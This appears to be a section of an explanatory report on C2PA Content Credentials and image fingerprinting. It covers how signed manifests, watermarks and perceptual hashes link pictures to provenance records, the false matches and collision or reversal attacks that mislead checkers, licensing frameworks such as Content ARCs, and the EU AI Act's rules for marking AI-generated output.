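The lookup that connects the travel blog's copy to the photographer's refusal can also return the picture's history, such as which camera took it, who edited it and whether an AI system made any part of it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main standard for these histories, which companies present to the public as Content Credentials. Fingerprint errors do a different kind of harm here, because a wrong match attaches a record with a valid digital signature to the wrong picture.

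### A signed list and an exact hash

A Content Credential, or manifest, is a list of statements about one file. If the photographer's camera supports C2PA, it records in the list that it captured the harbour picture, adds a cryptographic hash of the image data and signs the list with a private key. A time-stamping service can add proof of when the signature existed. If she then crops the picture in an editing program that also supports C2PA, the program signs a second manifest that describes the crop and names the first picture as its source.

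Anyone who receives the file can check the signature to see who signed the list and whether it has changed since. Their software then recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the list. This exact link is called a hard binding, and the C2PA specification requires one in every standard manifest. If someone moves the list to a different picture, the hashes no longer match.

A signature doesn't make the signed statements true, and the signer doesn't vouch for all of them. The specification distinguishes the signer's own statements from those the signer only passes on, such as text a person has typed in. If someone types a copyright notice into an editing program, the program's valid signature may prove only that the notice hasn't changed since it was signed.

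The travel blog's software deletes the manifest with the rest of the metadata, as social media platforms often do. Keeping the manifest wouldn't be enough, because shrinking the picture changes its bytes and breaks the hard binding. The blog would need software that supports C2PA and signs a new manifest for the smaller version.

### Finding the record again

The photographer can guard against this by storing a copy of her manifest in an online repository, together with a soft binding, which is either a fingerprint of the picture or an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels that encodes a number. Under C2PA's implementation guidance, a reader's software finds the manifest for a bare copy by picking an algorithm, computing the fingerprint or reading the watermark, and sending the result to one or more repositories. Each repository returns the identifiers of the manifests that match,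 and the software downloads them. There is no central repository, and vendors and industries are setting up their own.

The software can still verify the signature on a recovered manifest. But the hash in the manifest was computed from the original file, so the software can't use it to confirm that the blog's copy shows the same picture, and only the soft binding connects that copy to the record.

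C2PA's rules partly account for this weakness. The specification permits any number of soft bindings in a manifest, including none, and forbids using one as a hard binding. C2PA's guidance warns that different pictures can produce the same soft binding, either by accident or because somebody attacked the hash. It recommends verifying each match, for instance by having a person compare the copy with a thumbnail stored in the manifest. But the guidance is optional and gives no match threshold or acceptable error rate, so two repositories with the same records could return different histories for the same picture.

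Even a correct match can do harm. Suppose a photojournalist removes her location from a manifest before publishing a picture, but a repository still holds an earlier manifest that includes it. A search using the published picture's fingerprint may return both manifests. C2PA therefore recommends that soft bindings be opt-in and that creators be able to choose which manifests the public may query.

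### Copies without a history

When a lookup misses a match, the copy appears to have no provenance record. As long as most pictures have no record, a reader who finds nothing is no worse off than before. A missed match does harm when people treat the missing record as evidence of a picture's origin. If a lookup in an AI company's database misses a cropped copy of a picture made by the company's own generator, a reader may conclude that the picture is a photograph. An AI developer who relies on such lookups to keep generated pictures out of a training set would include it as a photograph.

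### Someone else's signed record

A false match links a picture to another picture's provenance record. Repositories of manifests could grow much larger than opt-out registries, because cameras and image generators can produce a record for every picture they make. With a billion records and a matching threshold of 8 bits, fully random 64-bit codes would wrongly match about 24% of unrelated pictures to at least one record. Image-Codes are less random by design, which raises the share to about 72%.

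Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse (2025), in *Content ARCs*, make a related criticism of the ISCC. They estimate the chance of a collision among *n* random 64-bit codes as

*P*(*n*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*n*²/2⁶⁵)

which reaches 50% at about 5 billion pictures. This is the chance that any two of the 5 billion share a code. A reader who looks up one unrelated picture has a far smaller chance of hitting an identical code, about one in 3.7 billion. The match threshold does much more damage. If codes up to 8 bits apart count as matches, the same lookup returns 1.4 false matches on average. Balan and colleagues are right that 64 bits are too few at this scale, but the main reason is the threshold, which their formula doesn't include.

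People can easily spot a wrong match between unrelated pictures. A reader who looks up a picture of a harbour and gets the record for a giraffe will ignore it. But a platform that labels pictures automatically, or a developer who checks a billion of them, has nobody to notice such errors.

### Edited fakes that match the original

Suppose someone uses an AI tool to add a warship to the harbour picture, deletes the metadata and publishes the result as news. If the picture is 3,200 × 2,400 pixels and the ship is 300 pixels long and 75 high, it covers about three of the 1,024 grey pixels the software uses to compute the Image-Code. The code will probably change by only a few bits, so the lookup will return the photographer's signed record. Steinebach and Yannikos found this weakness in their tests of AI-repainted pictures.

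The fingerprint has worked as designed, since the fake is a copy of her photograph with a small change. A better perceptual hash won't solve the problem, and one that tolerates larger edits will tend to match more fakes.

The harm depends on what the reader sees. If a browser shows only a badge with the photographer's name and the date she took the picture, the warship appears to be part of the photo she signed. If it shows the matched original beside the copy, the reader can see that the ship was added.

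One C2PA scenario relies on the earlier timestamp to identify the original. A citizen journalist films civil unrest and stores a signed manifest in a repository. Years later, someone strips the manifest from her video, signs a new one and presents the video as recent. A news producer looks up the video's soft binding, finds the journalist's manifest with its earlier timestamp, and rejects the new version. This works only if the real author signed first. C2PA also allows manifests for media that existed before the standard did, so if nobody has signed an old video, an impostor can get the earliest timestamp.

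Researchers at Microsoft disagree with C2PA about who should see fingerprint matches. C2PA recommends showing them to the user for manual review. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*, the Microsoft researchers want public tools to display only high-confidence results and to leave possible fingerprint matches to forensic specialists, because unreliable results could add to confusion. Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026) says they exclude fingerprints from high-confidence results because of the risk of collisions and the cost of running large databases.

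Ordinary readers can tell whether two pictures show the same harbour, so C2PA's approach suits shrunken and recompressed copies. It is weaker for subtle edits, such as a changed number on a sign, which a reader may miss in a thumbnail. A public tool could still help by presenting a match as a possible earlier version of the picture rather than as its history.

### Who gains from attacking the link

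The published evasion attacks are more relevant to provenance records than to opt-out registries, because the person who wants to deceive publishes the picture and somebody else checks it. In an opt-out registry, the developer who might want to cheat also runs the check and can skip it.

Someone who passes off AI output as a photograph benefits from evading detection. Deleting the metadata takes no skill, so the remaining obstacles are the watermark and any fingerprint the AI company has stored. The person must defeat both or use a generator that doesn't mark its output.

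A collision attack could link a fake image to the provenance record of a trusted news agency's photograph. The attack is worth the effort only when the fake isn't based on a real photograph, since an edited photograph may match its original anyway. It is easier to match any one of an agency's many photographs than a specific one, such as the harbour picture. A person who compares the fake with the matched photograph can still see that they differ.

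Deceivers can also make real content look AI-generated or fakes look real. Campus Technology and The Decoder both describe these tactics, which the Microsoft researchers call reversal attacks. A politician caught on camera, for example, would benefit if a checking tool labelled the recording as synthetic.

The same mix-up can happen without an attacker. Suppose a newspaper reader sharpens a genuine press photograph with an AI tool, and the tool's operator stores a fingerprint of the result. The operator's record correctly describes the reader's version as AI-manipulated, but the original photograph now matches that record too, although nobody at the newspaper used AI.

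### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark has to go into the pixels before publication, so it can't protect copies that are already circulating. A fingerprint can protect those copies, and it leaves the picture unchanged. But software has to search for similar codes to match a fingerprint, while a watermark gives it a number to look up exactly.

Accidental matches are much rarer with watermarks than with fingerprints. If a watermark system uses 64-bit numbers and the software extracts a random one from a picture that has no watermark, the chance that it belongs to one of 6.6 million records is about one in 2.8 trillion. Searching the same records for fingerprints within 8 bits of a random one gives a false match about once in 550 lookups. Real watermarks use error correction, which narrows the gap by accepting slightly damaged numbers.

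Campus Technology reports that attackers can remove or reverse-engineer watermarks, particularly when a consumer device embeds them. An attacker may also copy a watermark from a genuine picture onto a fake, so that the fake points to the genuine picture's manifest. C2PA suggests countering this by storing a fingerprint in the manifest. Software finds the manifest through the watermark, then compares the stored fingerprint with that of the picture being checked.

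Fingerprints are far more reliable when the software compares one pair of codes instead of searching millions. Two random 64-bit codes differ by 20 bits or fewer about 0.18% of the time, which is the same as the chance of a false match when searching 6.6 million records with a threshold of 8 bits. A one-pair check can therefore use a threshold of 20 bits, which, judging by the tests of pHash, would accept most copies with a small crop or an added logo.

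Microsoft's researchers favour a similar combination. One of them explains in *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online* that linking a C2PA record to an invisible watermark can give relatively high confidence about where a picture came from. The table compares what the three methods do in different situations.

| Situation | Signed metadata | Watermark | Fingerprint lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
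| A platform strips the metadata | Lost | Finds the record | Finds the record |
| Someone crops the picture | Hash no longer matches | Depends on the watermark | Often misses the record |
| Someone copies the watermark onto another picture | Unaffected | Finds the wrong record | Reveals the mismatch |
| Someone adds a warship and deletes the metadata | Lost | Probably finds the original's record | Probably finds the original's record |
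| The copy predates any record | Missing | Missing | Works once someone registers the picture |
| The signer made a false statement | Repeats it | Leads to it | Leads to it |
| An AI tool marks and stores nothing | Missing | Missing | Finds nothing |

Combining the methods solves the problems of stripped metadata and copied watermarks, but it doesn't help in the warship case and can make it worse. With metadata alone, the fake would have no record or a broken one, which might make a careful reader suspicious. A recovery system attaches the genuine record to the fake, because it can't distinguish accidental removal of metadata by a platform from deliberate removal by a forger.

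### When the record also carries a licence

Content ARCs (authenticity, rights, compensation) adds licences and payments to these records. The photographer would sign a manifest for her picture, register a fingerprint or watermark for it, and attach a software-readable licence that she can change later. A developer who found the blog's copy would look it up, read her terms and pay her, perhaps automatically. Balan and colleagues want this to make opt-in practical, so that developers ask permission for each work instead of relying on owners to refuse.

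Errors would then affect the photographer differently than in an opt-out registry. If the lookup misses a cropped copy, a developer who follows the rules leaves it out. She loses a fee, but nobody trains on her picture against her will. If the lookup wrongly matches the other photographer's picture of the quay to her licence, the developer pays the wrong person and trains on a work whose owner never agreed. A licence registry should therefore match strictly, as a registry of free works should.

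EKILA, an earlier prototype, uses fingerprints to find the training pictures most like an AI-generated picture and pays their owners. Balan and colleagues point out that this similarity doesn't show which pictures influenced the model. If both photographers' harbour pictures were in the training set, the photographers might share a payment that only one of them, or neither, had earned.

The framework is still mostly a plan. Of the seven existing systems that Balan and colleagues compare, only EKILA, JPEG Trust and Fox Verify use fingerprints or watermarks to identify content, and none covers the whole chain from record to payment. Fox Verify, a licensing system for news content, uses PDQ to find a picture's record. Balan and colleagues know of no field studies showing how the framework would fit real businesses.

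Version 2 of C2PA moved the statement about AI training out of the core standard and into a community extension. A checking program that handles only the core standard could therefore confirm where the harbour picture came from but miss the photographer's refusal to allow AI training.

Standardising better fingerprints is difficult too. Balan and colleagues argue that only open standards will be widely adopted, but that the best current methods depend on trained networks, which change too quickly for standards bodies. So companies are adopting particular open-source models, which splits the field into groups of systems that can't read each other's identifiers.

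### EU rules on marking AI output

The AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect it as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty covers AI systems, not cameras, so genuine photographs will often have no record.

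*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts signing it as an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that choose another route must justify it to national authorities. Providers that sign must generally mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. IPTC (2026), the news industry's metadata standards body, observes that only C2PA currently meets the criteria for the metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, the short pieces of words that language models process.

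The Code makes both fingerprinting and logging (storing the output itself for later lookup) optional. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest fingerprints for sound and pictures and logging for text, but they consider neither sufficient without other marks. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the Code's first draft had required these measures "where necessary".

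The Code's robustness requirements would be hard for a fingerprint to meet alone. They cover cropping, mirroring, rotation, screenshots, printing and rescanning, and deliberate removal or copying of marks. PDQ and the Image-Code perform poorly on several of these. But the Code applies the requirements to all of a company's marks together, so a fingerprint could still catch copies that have lost their watermark. The Code requires companies to measure their error rates on both their own and other content, but it sets no maximum.

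Its privacy rules also weaken fingerprinting and logging. A company may store only the system's output, must delete logs once they have served their purpose, and must give users control over what it logs and for how long. Someone who plans to deceive could use that control to keep a picture out of the database without attacking the hash.

The Code also requires a free detection tool, open to the public wherever the public may see the content. A deceiver can use the same tool to check whether an altered picture still carries a detectable mark. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to limit the number of requests, which can work for a secret watermark detector but not for a fingerprint that people can compute themselves. If a company replaces its tool, the new one must still detect everything the company has already marked. That makes it hard to switch to a better perceptual hash, because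 the company needs its old output to compute the new codes, and the privacy rules may have required it to delete that output.

The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the part of the Code for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Stanciuc (2026), Anthropic has begun watermarking Claude's output worldwide. The Commission's list doesn't show which signatories also use fingerprints or logs. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared tool or a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use. The Code sets no equivalent deadline for fingerprint databases, so anyone checking a picture against several companies' fingerprints might have to query each company separately.
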